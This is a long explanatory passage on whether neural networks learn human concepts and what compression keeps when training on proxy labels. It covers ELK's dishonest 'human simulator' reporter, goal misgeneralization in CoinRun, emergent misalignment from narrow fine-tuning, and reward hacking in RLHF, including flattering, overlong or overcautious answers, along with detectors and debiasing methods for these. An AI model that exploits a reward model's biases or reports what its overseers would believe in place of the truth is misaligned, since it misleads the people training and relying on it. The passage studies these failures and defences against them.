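John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has a different reason for expecting networks to learn human concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a wide range of learners, including people and neural networks, will arrive at much the same concepts even if they have different goals. He expects this because most details of the world affect only their immediate surroundings. A mouse fleeing from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it's running, but not how each of the cat's hairs is moving, because noise drowns out the effects of those movements before they reach the mouse. Most other creatures near the cat would need the same summary.

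Wentworth also describes this information as redundant, meaning that many separate parts of a system reveal it. Any small patch of a spinning gear is enough to work out how fast the whole gear is turning, but not the velocity of a single distant atom.

One of his definitions makes this precise. Take a set of variables, pick one at random, and redraw it from its distribution given all the others. Repeat this many times. The information about the original values that survives is redundant. For example, suppose three photographs show the same animal, and each reveals its species (cow or camel) and whether its eyes were shut at that moment. If all the possibilities are equally likely, the photographs contain four bits, one for the species and three for the eyes. Redrawing one photograph leaves the species unchanged, because the other two determine it, but randomizes whether the eyes are shut.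 After many rounds, only the species survives, so one bit is redundant.

A bottleneck gives a different answer from redundancy because it depends on a label, which redundancy does not involve. If the label is whether the eyes were shut in the second photograph, the minimal sufficient representation keeps that bit and discards the species.

Redundancy doesn't rule out shortcuts, though. If the animal stayed in the same place, all three photographs would also show whether it was standing on grass, so the ground would be just as redundant as the species. The hypothesis gives a reason to expect networks can represent cows, but it doesn't predict that a classifier will use the cow rather than the grass.

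### Objections and Wentworth's replies

Critics of this research programme argued in 2023 that its theorems were about information and ignored how learners represent it. With a good cipher, for example, the encrypted text determines the original, so the two have the maximum possible mutual information, but nobody can feasibly recover one from the other without the key. Similarly, two learners could hold the same information in forms that neither could translate, and human-like concepts in a network would be of little use if nobody could read them. Wentworth agreed completely and said this had become his main line of work.

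Another objection to Wentworth's view is that redundancy depends on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles drift together, so that the position of one helps to predict that of the other. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the gap between the particles, which can be independent. The redundant information then disappears, although both descriptions contain the same facts. Wentworth replied that physical causes act locally, which gives a strong reason to prefer some divisions over others. His critics doubted that this was enough, because the centre of mass is a reasonable variable and a series of local changes can add up to a non-local one.

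The theorems also mostly describe infinite limits. Wentworth's telephone theorem is about a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, like a message passed down a line of people. Information about the start never increases along the chain, so it approaches a limit. The information that survives indefinitely must pass almost perfectly from each link to the next. But most useful concepts matter only over limited distances. For example, a gear's speed is relevant to someone standing nearby but not to someone in another galaxy. The theorem also doesn't prove that the surviving information fits in a small summary. Wentworth accepted both points and admitted that he had claimed too much about the size of the summaries.

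The critics' other main complaint was the lack of major experiments nearly two years after Wentworth had announced a project to test the hypothesis. He said that he had run some simple checks on networks trained on MNIST, and that he was trying to find the right theory quickly rather than build a defensible case. Evidence from other researchers was mixed. Separately trained image networks often develop similar features, but McCoy, Min and Linzen found in 2019 that separate training runs of BERT can generalise differently.

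### When agents with different goals keep the same information

The essay *Natural Abstraction* studies the simplest version of the question. An agent observes the state of the world, must encode it as one of a limited number of messages, and then chooses an action using the message alone. Its reward depends on the state and the action. The essay examines when agents with different goals would choose the same encoding.

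If their goals can be anything, agents rarely agree on which encoding is best. For example, if pictures show a cow or a camel on grass or sand, and only two messages are allowed, a dairy farmer would want the message to identify the animal, while a builder would want it to identify the ground. The essay builds on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which says that every possible agent finds one encoding at least as good as another only if the second can be computed from the first, perhaps with added noise. An encoding with more bits may still be worse for some agents because it leaves out information they need.

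Agents can agree when they share a world and differ only in which outcomes they prefer. One of the essay's examples amounts to a game in which a machine displays a random letter from A to D and a random number from 1 to 5. The player names any prize and then states either the letter or the number. A correct answer wins the prize, except that the machine fails 1% of the time when the player answers with the letter.

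With four messages, encoding the letter wins 99% of the time, while encoding the number wins at most 80%, since two of the five numbers have to share a message. Every player should therefore encode the letter, whichever prize they want. With five messages, encoding the number always wins, so every player should switch.

Players with the same capacity agree completely, but the letter and the number are independent, so players with different capacities keep unrelated information. In another of the essay's examples, agents agree with four messages, disagree with five to thirteen, and agree again with fourteen. If real environments behaved like this, a large network might not share the concepts of a small one, or of a person. The essay doesn't argue that they do. Its examples are designed to produce the agreement, and it assumes that agents choose the best action for each message and face no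 penalty for computation.

The essay also covers the case where every goal depends on the observation only through some underlying system S. The smallest encoding that is best for all these goals is then the minimal sufficient representation, with S as the label. Compressing for the label "cow or camel" therefore keeps what everyone would want only if all anyone cares about is whether the animal is a cow or a camel.

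### Many questions instead of one label

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with many questions at once. According to *Condensation and relevance*, ordinary compression "mashes all the information together", whereas condensation sorts it so that answering a typical question requires only a small part. In the three-photograph example, an ordinary compressed file might mix all four bits, so that reading one photograph means decoding everything. A condensed description stores the species once, since all three photographs share it, and stores the state of the eyes separately for each. Describing any one photograph then takes two bits and any two takes three, the minimum in each case.

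*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* explains when this leads to agreement. If two descriptions reach the minimum for every subset of the observations, each concept in one contains the same information as its counterpart in the other, when each concept is counted together with any broader concepts above it. A description can reach the minimum exactly only if each observation reveals all the shared concepts that apply to it. One clear photograph is enough to identify a cow, but a blurred one may not be. Eisenstat has a weaker theorem for such cases that allows for some error.

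These conditions concern every subset of the observations, while a classifier only has to predict one label. Predicting text comes closer to meeting them, because different passages depend on different facts about the same things. A model trained to predict what people write about a cow's milk, calves and price benefits more from representing the cow than a model trained only to distinguish cows from camels. This may partly explain why even Word2Vec, which learns only from which words occur near each other, groups everyday nouns roughly as people do.

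## What does compression keep when the training target is a proxy?

Even if a network can represent the concept people have in mind, training it to use that concept requires labels. Often the only labels available are people's judgements, which are sometimes wrong. These labels are a proxy target because they usually, but not always, match what people want.

Let V be what people want and P be the label. Suppose a guard watches videos of a vault and says whether the diamond is still there. V is whether the diamond is there, and P is the guard's answer. The diamond is there in 50% of the videos, and a thief has visibly taken it in 45%. In the other 5%, the thief has replaced it with a fake that reflects light slightly differently. The guard never notices the difference and says the diamond is there.

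If the video fully determines the guard's answer, the minimal sufficient representation for P is that answer. The derivation that earlier gave the information about the ground in a cow photograph now gives

I(V;Z) = I(V;P)

Here the code keeps 0.76 bits of information about the diamond, out of 1 bit of uncertainty. The missing 0.24 bits would separate real diamonds from fakes. Both get the code "safe", so no last layer could tell them apart. Compressing perfectly for the guard's answers therefore preserves all of the guard's mistakes and discards the information needed to detect them.

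### Three assumptions in the argument

The argument assumes that the representation is minimal, which is not true of ordinary networks. A network trained on the guard's answers might still represent the odd reflections, just as the networks of Kirichenko and colleagues still represented digits that didn't affect their answers. But to extract that information, Kirichenko and colleagues needed correctly labelled images to fit new last layers. That method wouldn't work here, because the guard who supplies the labels can't recognise the fakes, so nobody has correct labels for them.

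It also assumes that P is deterministic. If several guards label the videos and sometimes disagree, the minimal sufficient representation keeps the probability that a guard will say "safe". If 99% of guards accept a video of a real diamond and 70% accept a video of a fake, the two videos have different codes. But a video of a real diamond in poor light that only 70% of guards accept would share a code with the fake. The representation sorts videos by how convincing they are, which only partly matches whether the diamond is there.

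The last assumption is that P and V differ somewhere in the training data. If no thief in training leaves a fake, P and V do equally well, as the animal and the ground do when no cow stands on sand. If some thieves leave fakes, V alone carries only 0.76 of the 0.99 bits in the guard's answers, so it isn't a sufficient representation. Ideal compression for P therefore never favours V over P.

### The diamond and the camera

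*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies a harder version of the vault problem. An AI system operates the vault's defences. Its predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good. Some of these plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

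The predictor is not trained on P, so the formal argument doesn't apply to it directly. To predict the footage correctly after tampering, it probably has to represent the tampering. The difficulty is extracting this information. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on cases simple enough that they could be confident of the answer.

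*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes two reporters that would do equally well on cases people can label reliably. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's representation that corresponds to the diamond and reports it. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. They give different answers only when the video would fool a person, and people can't reliably label those cases. If people make systematic mistakes in the training labels, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does.

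Christiano and colleagues argue that a penalty on complexity may not favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to include a whole model of how people reason about videos, while the translator only has to encode how the predictor represents a few concepts, such as "diamond". But the translator can grow with the predictor's model of the world, and the simulator's size depends only on the human's. If the predictor represents the room as atoms, or as something stranger, the rule that picks out a diamond could be longer than a model of a person looking at a video.

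They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three simple rules. Imagine people who can see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and who have learned to recognise certain moving objects from these counts. The predictor tracks every cell. To report an object, the translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes it up, and this takes more bits as objects get bigger. The human simulator stores rules such as "this kind of object moves diagonally", which grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the simulator is shorter. (This assumes that the patterns have no short description themselves, as they would if they consisted of repeated parts.)

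Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about a penalty on computing time, though it has a similar weakness. The predictor has already computed what happened in the vault, and the translator can reuse that computation, while the human simulator has to run its own inference from the video. The penalty fails if simulating human reasoning takes little enough computing time in the training cases. They leave open whether someone could design training cases where it takes a lot.

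Some entrants in a prize competition for solutions to the problem proposed compression in the bottleneck's sense. They would compress the predictor's state into a small representation that could be used to answer many questions about the world but not to reconstruct the camera's video. A reporter working from this representation would struggle to simulate a person watching the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the compressor itself simulates the person and encodes only that person's beliefs about the answers. This encoding would be shorter than any that a direct translator could use, because it would discard everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to a person. It would also copy the person's errors. The counterexample has the same structure as the formal argument, with the person's beliefs as P.

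The centre adds that finding this ideal encoding might take far too much computation. In practice, it expects the best compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can find any plausible case where it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that simplicity and compression don't guarantee an honest reporter, but not how often training would produce a dishonest one.

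### When the learner already has the concept

Wentworth makes a more hopeful argument in the essay *Alignment By Default*. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that networks will share many human concepts. In the essay's scenario, a network first learns to predict a lot of unlabelled data and develops simple representations of concepts like "tree". People then train it on labels that are a noisy proxy for what they want. If the network already has a concept close to what people want, it would use that concept to predict the labels, because this is an easy way to score well and learning exactly how people produced the labels is much harder.

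One commenter on the essay compares this to someone who doesn't speak your language pointing at two power outlets. You would take them to mean "power outlets", not "places to avoid touching with a screwdriver", although both meanings fit what they pointed at.

Wentworth says the labels have to be good enough to identify the right concept but too poor for the network to learn how people produced them, and that there may be no labels that meet both conditions. He puts the chance that networks trained for prediction will have a simple representation of human values at about 70%, and the chance that the second step then works at 10–20%, which makes about 10% overall. He thinks the most likely cause of failure is that developers will try different training methods and keep whichever seem to work, which favours systems that look as if they do what people want. In the comments, he is fairly confident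 that networks will share concepts of the things people care about, such as trees and other people, but much less confident about human values themselves, which makes "diamond" an easier case than "a good outcome".

A network trained on human writing has also learned a lot about what people believe and approve of. If people supply the labels, those concepts may be as easy for the network to use as V, and they fit the labels better than V does.

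### How much data makes the errors worth learning?

The description-length theory of Marty and colleagues can turn this disagreement into a calculation. Suppose a model of the guard takes Δ more bits to describe than a model that uses V, and the guard gets a fraction ε of the labels wrong, equally often in both directions. The errors depend on the video, so a good enough model of the guard could predict all of them.

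A model that uses V can only allow for errors at the right overall rate. This costs it an extra h(ε) bits per label, where h is the same entropy function as in the Colored MNIST calculations. The model of the guard has the shorter total description once the number of labels exceeds

N = Δ / h(ε)

The table uses an invented value of 10,000 bits for Δ.

| Labels that are wrong | Extra cost per label of using V | Labels needed before modelling the guard is cheaper | Wrong labels among them |
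|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 bits | 21,000 | 2,100 |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 124,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 bits | 877,000 | 880 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 bits | 6.8 million | 680 |

From the top row to the bottom, the error rate falls a thousandfold, but the number of wrong labels needed for the switch falls only about threefold. The switch depends mostly on the total number of systematic errors in the training set. More careful labelling therefore lets developers use more data before training favours learning the errors. Purely random errors don't count, because a model of the guard can't predict them either.

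Christiano and colleagues use a stricter rule. If training an honest reporter takes 10,000 labels, they want an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, so that practically none of the labels are wrong. They acknowledge that training could tolerate a few errors if it already favoured the honest reporter. With a Δ of 10,000 bits, it could tolerate hundreds.

But Wentworth's window doesn't exist when Δ is negative, as it is in the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues. In those cases, the human simulator has a shorter description than the direct translator and predicts the labels at least as well, so it is preferred with any amount of data.

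Pretraining could increase or decrease Δ. Marty and colleagues suggest that it makes complex features easier to use, which favors V. But if the predictor already models people, a reporter trained together with it can reuse that model, and Christiano and colleagues think this is almost inevitable. If this reduces Δ to 100 bits and 1% of labels are wrong, the model of the guard gives the shorter total description after about 1,200 labels, of which only 12 are wrong.

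A network also needn't learn the guard's errors all at once. A rule such as "guards miss fakes in dim light" might add very little complexity to a model that uses V, so a network could learn the most common kinds of error early and keep using V elsewhere. Nobody has measured Δ for a human judge and a large model, so these numbers only illustrate the disagreement.

### An agent that ran past the coin

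CoinRun, a simple platform game, provided an early example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. Agents did this less often when a small share of the training levels had the coin in a random place.

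The result supports the pessimists' claim that a network can learn the unintended goal when two goals agree throughout training. But the agents learned from scratch, so they had no concept of a coin, and Wentworth's argument is about networks that already have the relevant concept. The reward was also correct, since agents received it only for reaching the coin. CoinRun is like the vault with no fakes in training, so it can't show whether a network would learn a labeller's mistakes.

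### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Language models start with many more concepts, and recent experiments show how those concepts affect what the models learn from narrow data. A chat model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored", which is called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it more reliably by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

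A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn "give bad medical advice" or "give harmful answers". Both rules fit the training data, but the narrow one needs a condition limiting it to medical questions. If the model already represents harmfulness in general, learning the broad rule may require a smaller change to the model.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found evidence that the necessary change can be very small. They produced emergent misalignment by adding rank-1 adapters to nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. Each adapter can change its layer's output only along a single direction. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from the model's activations and could use it to increase or reduce misaligned behaviour. Models trained on different harmful datasets had similar directions.

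Soligo and colleagues later found that the broad solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, as judged by its efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights reduces the training loss a lot, and stable if small disturbances to the weights don't undo it. A solution with both properties should take fewer bits to describe, because it needs a smaller change and the weights can be less precise, though neither property is the same as description length.

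Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run was much less misaligned than another run with a similar or higher training loss. This fits the claim that the broad solution is easier to find, but the evidence is weak because the experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and different schedules may all lead to the same kind of solution.

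These results support the mechanism in *Alignment By Default*. A pretrained model seems to use a general concept it already has instead of learning the narrowest rule that fits the data. The results don't support the hope that this concept will be the one people want, since the developers of a medical chatbot would want neither general harmfulness nor bad medical advice. They also don't test whether a model would ignore a labeller's errors, because both the narrow and broad rules fit all the training data.

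### How general is the general solution?

Researchers still disagree about why emergent misalignment happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona the model already contains, the model responds to the intent the data imply, or the training process favours broad solutions.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is less general than it looks. They tested fine-tuned models on 822 prompts from real users and had another model rate how evil the answers were. The ratings fell as the prompts got further from the training data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and rating was −0.73. If a model had just learned "give harmful answers", distance should have mattered much less.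 When they instructed a model to be evil instead of fine-tuning it, distance made no difference.

The correlation overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. For three of the four datasets, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, which may have given the models more opportunity to be harmful. But the insecure-code dataset didn't have this problem and showed the same pattern.

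Li and colleagues also found that training examples written as code caused about half as much misalignment as examples with the same content written as advice. The misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

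So the models may have learned something like "give harmful answers to requests for advice". That is still broader than the training data required, but it includes a superficial property of the data, much as a classifier might learn "cow on grass". *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length, another superficial property, largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately. After the researchers equalised the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned again.

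Some of the misalignment may not come from learning a concept. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. This may be because any further training can partly overwrite a model's earlier safety training.

Good behaviour might generalise in the same way. In a summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who co-discovered emergent misalignment, Qureshi describes the possibility of "emergent alignment", where narrow training on good behaviour makes a model better behaved in general. This would be closer to what Wentworth hopes for. But examples of good behaviour usually come from people's judgements, so they fit both "do what is good" and "do what people will judge to be good". Broad generalisation alone wouldn't show which the model had learned.

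## Does compressing a reward model remove its biases?

Chatbot developers usually use a reward model to turn people's judgements into a training target. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. If the chosen answer scores r(w) and the rejected one scores r(l), the model's probability for that choice is σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ is the logistic function. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(w) − r(l)).

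The developers then train a language model, the policy, to write answers that score highly. During this training, the policy writes answers unlike any that people compared, and some score too highly because they are, for instance, long, flattering or overcautious. Researchers call this reward hacking. The usual defence is a KL penalty, which reduces the reward more the further the policy's token probabilities move from what they were before this training.

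An information bottleneck should remove whatever is irrelevant to people's preferences. But if raters favour long answers, length is relevant to their choices, so a sufficient representation has to keep it.

### Two ways for length to predict a choice

Length may predict raters' choices only because longer answers tend to contain more useful detail. If so, length adds no information once you know how good an answer is, just as the ground adds none once you know the animal, so ideal compression removes it. But if length itself sways the raters, it does add information about their choices, like the colour in Colored MNIST.

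As an example of the second kind, suppose one answer in each pair is better and one is longer, and quality and length are unrelated. Raters choose the better answer 90% of the time when it is the longer one and 70% of the time when it is the shorter one.

| What the representation keeps | Bits stored | Bits about the rater's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better | 1 | 0.278 |
| Which answer is longer | 1 | 0.029 |
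| Both | 2 | 0.325 |

A sufficient representation keeps both quality and length. Once it has quality, storing length takes another bit and adds only 0.047 bits of information about the raters' choice. A bottleneck with a penalty between 0.047 and 0.278 per stored bit therefore keeps quality and drops length. This works only because quality matters more to these raters than length does. If the effects of quality and length were swapped, the same bottleneck would keep length and drop quality.

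### InfoRM

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model that aims to maximise

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y)

where X is an answer together with its prompt and Y is the rater's choice. As in Fischer's conditional bottleneck, the penalty in this formula covers only superfluous information. The version they train uses the single-prior penalty of Alemi and colleagues instead, so it also penalises information that predicts the choice. The encoder is a language model with an extra output layer, and a small network converts Z into a score.

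Any reward model, compressed or not, gives the policy only a single score for each answer. Compression therefore reduces bias only if it changes which features the score depends on.

The first tests were simulations in which a large "gold" reward model replaced the human raters, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's gold score rose and then fell, while the score it was optimizing kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, whether or not the researchers had flipped 25% of the labels at random. This suggests that InfoRM copied the gold model more reliably. The simulations can't show that compression removes the raters' own biases, because they treat any bias in the gold model as correct.

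Miao and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter models on real human preferences and used GPT-4 as the judge. On prompts that test helpfulness, the InfoRM policy was judged better than one trained with an ordinary reward model in 54.5% of comparisons and worse in 12.0%. For summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 70.4% and 11.6%. Adding a KL penalty to the ordinary method cut InfoRM's lead on helpfulness to 49.0% against 19.5%. But GPT-4 is another proxy, and if it shares some of the raters' biases, it will favour policies that exploit them.

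The InfoRM paper also tracks the length of the policies' answers to show that InfoRM filters out length bias. It argues that raters care about detail and not "mere length", which would make length the kind of shortcut that compression can remove. But this is an assumption about the raters, and measuring the length of a policy's answers can't confirm it.

### Detecting reward hacking in the compressed space

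InfoRM's representation also gave some warning of reward hacking. GPT-4 labelled some of the policy's answers as hacked because they were overcautious, repetitive or beside the point. In InfoRM's representation, most of these lay far from the answers the model had written before reinforcement learning. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation were not a reliable sign of hacking.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turned this observation into a statistical test. They compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the earlier answers' representations, and measure how far a new answer z lies from them:

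D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to the typical spread in that direction. A deviation of 0.5 counts as 0.5 where answers typically vary by 1, but as 5 where they typically vary by 0.1. If the earlier answers follow a Gaussian distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so the researchers can flag any answer that had less than a 1% chance of being so far out. With ordinary reward models, the share of flagged answers rose sharply during training.

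They also subtract a multiple of D from the reward, which discourages the policy from writing such answers. This distance penalty helped most on prompts about harmful requests, where InfoRM alone still allowed some hacking. For Llama3-8B on these prompts, InfoRM won 25.1% of comparisons with an ordinary reward model that had a KL penalty, and lost 27.3%. With the distance penalty, it won 42.1% and lost 18.8%.

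A detector like this can only use information that the representation keeps. If Z kept only the score, the detector could detect only unusual scores, so its success suggests that Z is far from minimal. A policy might also become more flattering while its answers stay within the range of earlier ones, in which case the distance would give little warning.

Miao and colleagues also compared reward models on fixed pairs of answers. InfoRM was about as accurate as an ordinary model on data like its training set and more accurate on four other benchmarks. The gains were 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench, but only 0.4 to 1.2 points on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model. No benchmark showed a smaller gain than RM-Bench for any of the four language models they tried.

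### Removing a named bias

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that general compression can't guarantee the removal of any particular bias. With their method, DIR, the developer has to name the bias. If b records which of two answers is longer and Ŷ is the model's predicted choice, DIR aims to maximise

I(Ŷ; prompt and answers) − λ I(Ŷ; b)

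In practice, a small classifier learns to predict b from the difference between the two answers' hidden representations, and the reward model learns to make those representations less informative about b. The reward model's predicted choice depends on the answers only through these representations, so removing information about b from them also removes it from the predicted choice.

DIR nearly removed a reward model's bias towards formatting. The researchers added pairs to the training data in which an answer was labelled better just because it was in bold or laid out as a list. These pairs made up only about 2% of the data, but an ordinary reward model trained on it preferred bold text in 89.0% of test comparisons and lists in 92.5%. With DIR, the rates were 51.2% and 52.0%, where 50% is ideal. Deleting the biased pairs removed the preference equally well but lowered accuracy on RewardBench.

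The effect on length was much smaller. On RM-Bench, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.533 for an ordinary model and 0.468 with DIR, the lowest of the methods compared. One reason may be that the formatting labels were unrelated to quality, whereas longer answers often are better. If the better answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs, a representation that always identifies the better answer carries 0.12 bits about which is longer. Removing that information would make the model worse at judging quality, so an unbiased reward model wouldn't necessarily have a correlation of zero.

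The policies did improve. A Llama 3.1 policy trained with DIR wrote answers averaging 679 tokens, down from 754 for the original model. It scored an average of 66.2% across nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for a policy trained with InfoRM and 63.3% for one trained with a popular open-source reward model.

### Separating the features without naming them

Developers can't name a bias they don't know about. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, a method that doesn't require them to name any. CausalRM splits the representation into a "causal" part, which alone determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. As in the independence cross-entropy of Jacobsen and colleagues, an adversarial predictor learns to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal part, while the reward model learns to prevent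 this. Both parts have a compression penalty, and a decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from the two together.

This pushes everything that predicts the choice into the causal part, including length if it helps predict the choice. Yang and colleagues prove that the true causes can be recovered, up to a change of coordinates, but only under strong assumptions. The raters' choices must not depend on the shortcut once the causes are known. The data must also come from several environments, the shortcut must vary between them, and the learned representation must have the same distribution in all of them. CausalRM's training procedure doesn't separate environments or enforce the same distribution across them, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will work.

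CausalRM still gets good results. In a test on mathematics, each pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution. The researchers grouped solutions by length and measured the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. It was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods designed to remove length bias. The baseline models tended to favour shorter solutions here, so length bias doesn't always favour longer ones.

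InfoRM did badly on the same task. When the researchers changed only the final answer of a correct solution to a wrong one, the score fell in 86.1% of cases with CausalRM, 65.0% with an ordinary model and 29.1% with InfoRM. A policy trained with InfoRM often left out the final answer. Its accuracy averaged 48.0% on two standard problem sets, down from 66.9% before reinforcement learning.

Compression seems to have removed much of the intended feature in this case. The penalty may have been too strong, because Yang and colleagues gave InfoRM its recommended weight of 0.1 but used 0.001 in their own method. A weaker penalty might have kept the final answer.

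### Why did compression help at all?

InfoRM still made reward models more robust in several experiments. One possible reason is that it drops weak cues, as in the example with the raters. A weight of 0.1 would fall between the two thresholds in that example, although those numbers are invented. Another possible reason is that a bottleneck makes it harder to memorise random labelling errors. That could explain why InfoRM coped with flipped labels, but not why it also helped when the researchers hadn't flipped any.

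Two experiments with inserted phrases help test the first explanation. Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to some of the answers in their training data. In their most contaminated setting, always choosing the answer with the phrase would be right for 66% of training pairs, while the reward models were right about 86% of the time on unaltered test pairs. When the phrase appeared in the rejected answers at test, an ordinary model scored 79.7%, InfoRM 84.0% and DIR 86.2%. InfoRM could have outscored the ordinary model by ignoring the phrase because it was a weak cue.

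Yang and colleagues made the phrase much more informative by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. Choosing by the phrase alone would be right on 80% of training pairs, while reward models trained without the phrase were right on only about 71% of new pairs. A tight bottleneck should therefore drop the content of the answers before it drops the phrase.

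In the test data, the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected answers. The ordinary model lost 11.4 points compared with one trained on unaltered data, while InfoRM lost 4.0 and CausalRM 1.7. The objectives of InfoRM and CausalRM don't explain their smaller losses. The researchers added the phrase according to the raters' choices, so it carries information about those choices that the content lacks, and a sufficient representation has to keep that information.

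The ablations also count against the idea that compression removed the phrase's influence on the score. Removing the compression penalty from CausalRM's causal part lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on test data like the training set, but by 4.1 points on other data. Removing it from the non-causal part, which doesn't affect the score directly, lowered accuracy by 6.7 and 2.2 points respectively. The penalties may help mainly by making training more stable. With both removed, accuracy on data like the training set fell to 46.0%, which is worse than guessing.

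Length bias may have another cause. In the data Li and colleagues used for their length experiments, chosen answers were on average 84 tokens shorter than rejected ones, but the ordinary reward model still scored longer answers higher on RM-Bench. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, but nothing in the objective favours length. A more likely source is the language model they started from, which may already have associated length with quality. If so, a bottleneck could reduce length bias because the labels don't support that association, and the puzzle about sufficient representations wouldn't arise.

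### When one bias replaces another

Correcting one bias in a reward model can increase another in the policy trained on it. Suppose the reward is the sum of quality, length and flattery, weighted 1, 2 and 1, and developers stop training once the policy has moved a fixed straight-line distance in the space of these three traits. The policy earns the most reward by changing each trait in proportion to its weight, so flattery increases by 1/√6, or about 0.41, of that distance. If the developers remove the reward for length, flattery increases by 1/√2, or about 0.71, of the distance. Quality increases by the same amount as flattery in each case, so the correction makes the policy both better and more flattering.

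This depends on how the developers restrict the policy. If they subtract a fixed multiple of the squared distance from the reward instead of capping the distance, each trait's increase depends only on its own weight, so removing the reward for length leaves flattery unchanged.

When Li and colleagues used DIR to target length and the flattering phrase together, it reduced both biases, but each by less than when it targeted that bias alone. In their data, 40% of the pairs had been eligible to receive the phrase. Accuracy on pairs where the phrase appeared in the rejected answer was 82.6% for an ordinary model, 88.6% when DIR targeted only the phrase, and 84.4% when it targeted both. The correlation between length and score was 0.481 for the ordinary model, 0.424 when DIR targeted only length, and 0.445 when it targeted both. These are tests of reward models, so they don't show what a policy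 would exploit next.

### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

In mathematics, developers can reward a correct final answer without asking people which solution they prefer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that these outcome rewards lead language models to learn shortcuts instead of reasoning. They argue that process rewards, which judge each step of a solution, rule out these shortcuts.

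Let R be the reward, C the reasoning a problem requires and S a shortcut. Their first theorem assumes that S screens off C in training, meaning that C adds no information about R once S is known. It also assumes that networks need far fewer examples to learn S than to learn C. Under these assumptions, the theorem concludes that training favours a representation Z that is approximately a function of S, with I(Z;C|S) = 0.

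The equation is true by definition, because anything computed from S alone carries no information about C beyond what S gives. The claim that training tends to produce such a representation comes from the second assumption and an informal argument that models tend to learn whatever is easier to learn. The theorem doesn't cover the training process.

The screening assumption is also very strong. In the cow photographs with exact labels, the ground predicts the label 90% of the time, but the animal still adds 0.47 bits, so the ground doesn't screen off the animal. Colour doesn't screen off shape in Colored MNIST either. For a shortcut to screen off mathematical reasoning, it would have to predict the reward as well as the two together do. The wording of a problem may hint at the answer, but it would rarely be that informative. (The theorem has an approximate version, in which the information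 about C is small instead of zero.)

Chen and colleagues' second theorem says that the error on new kinds of problem is at least (1 − η)δ, where η is the share of problem types on which the shortcut works and δ is the minimum loss on the rest. This lower limit doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so they conclude that more data of the same kind won't fix the reasoning. But the proof assumes that the model relies on the shortcut however much data it has. In the theory of Marty and colleagues, a model that makes no errors in training eventually replaces a shortcut that makes even occasional ones.

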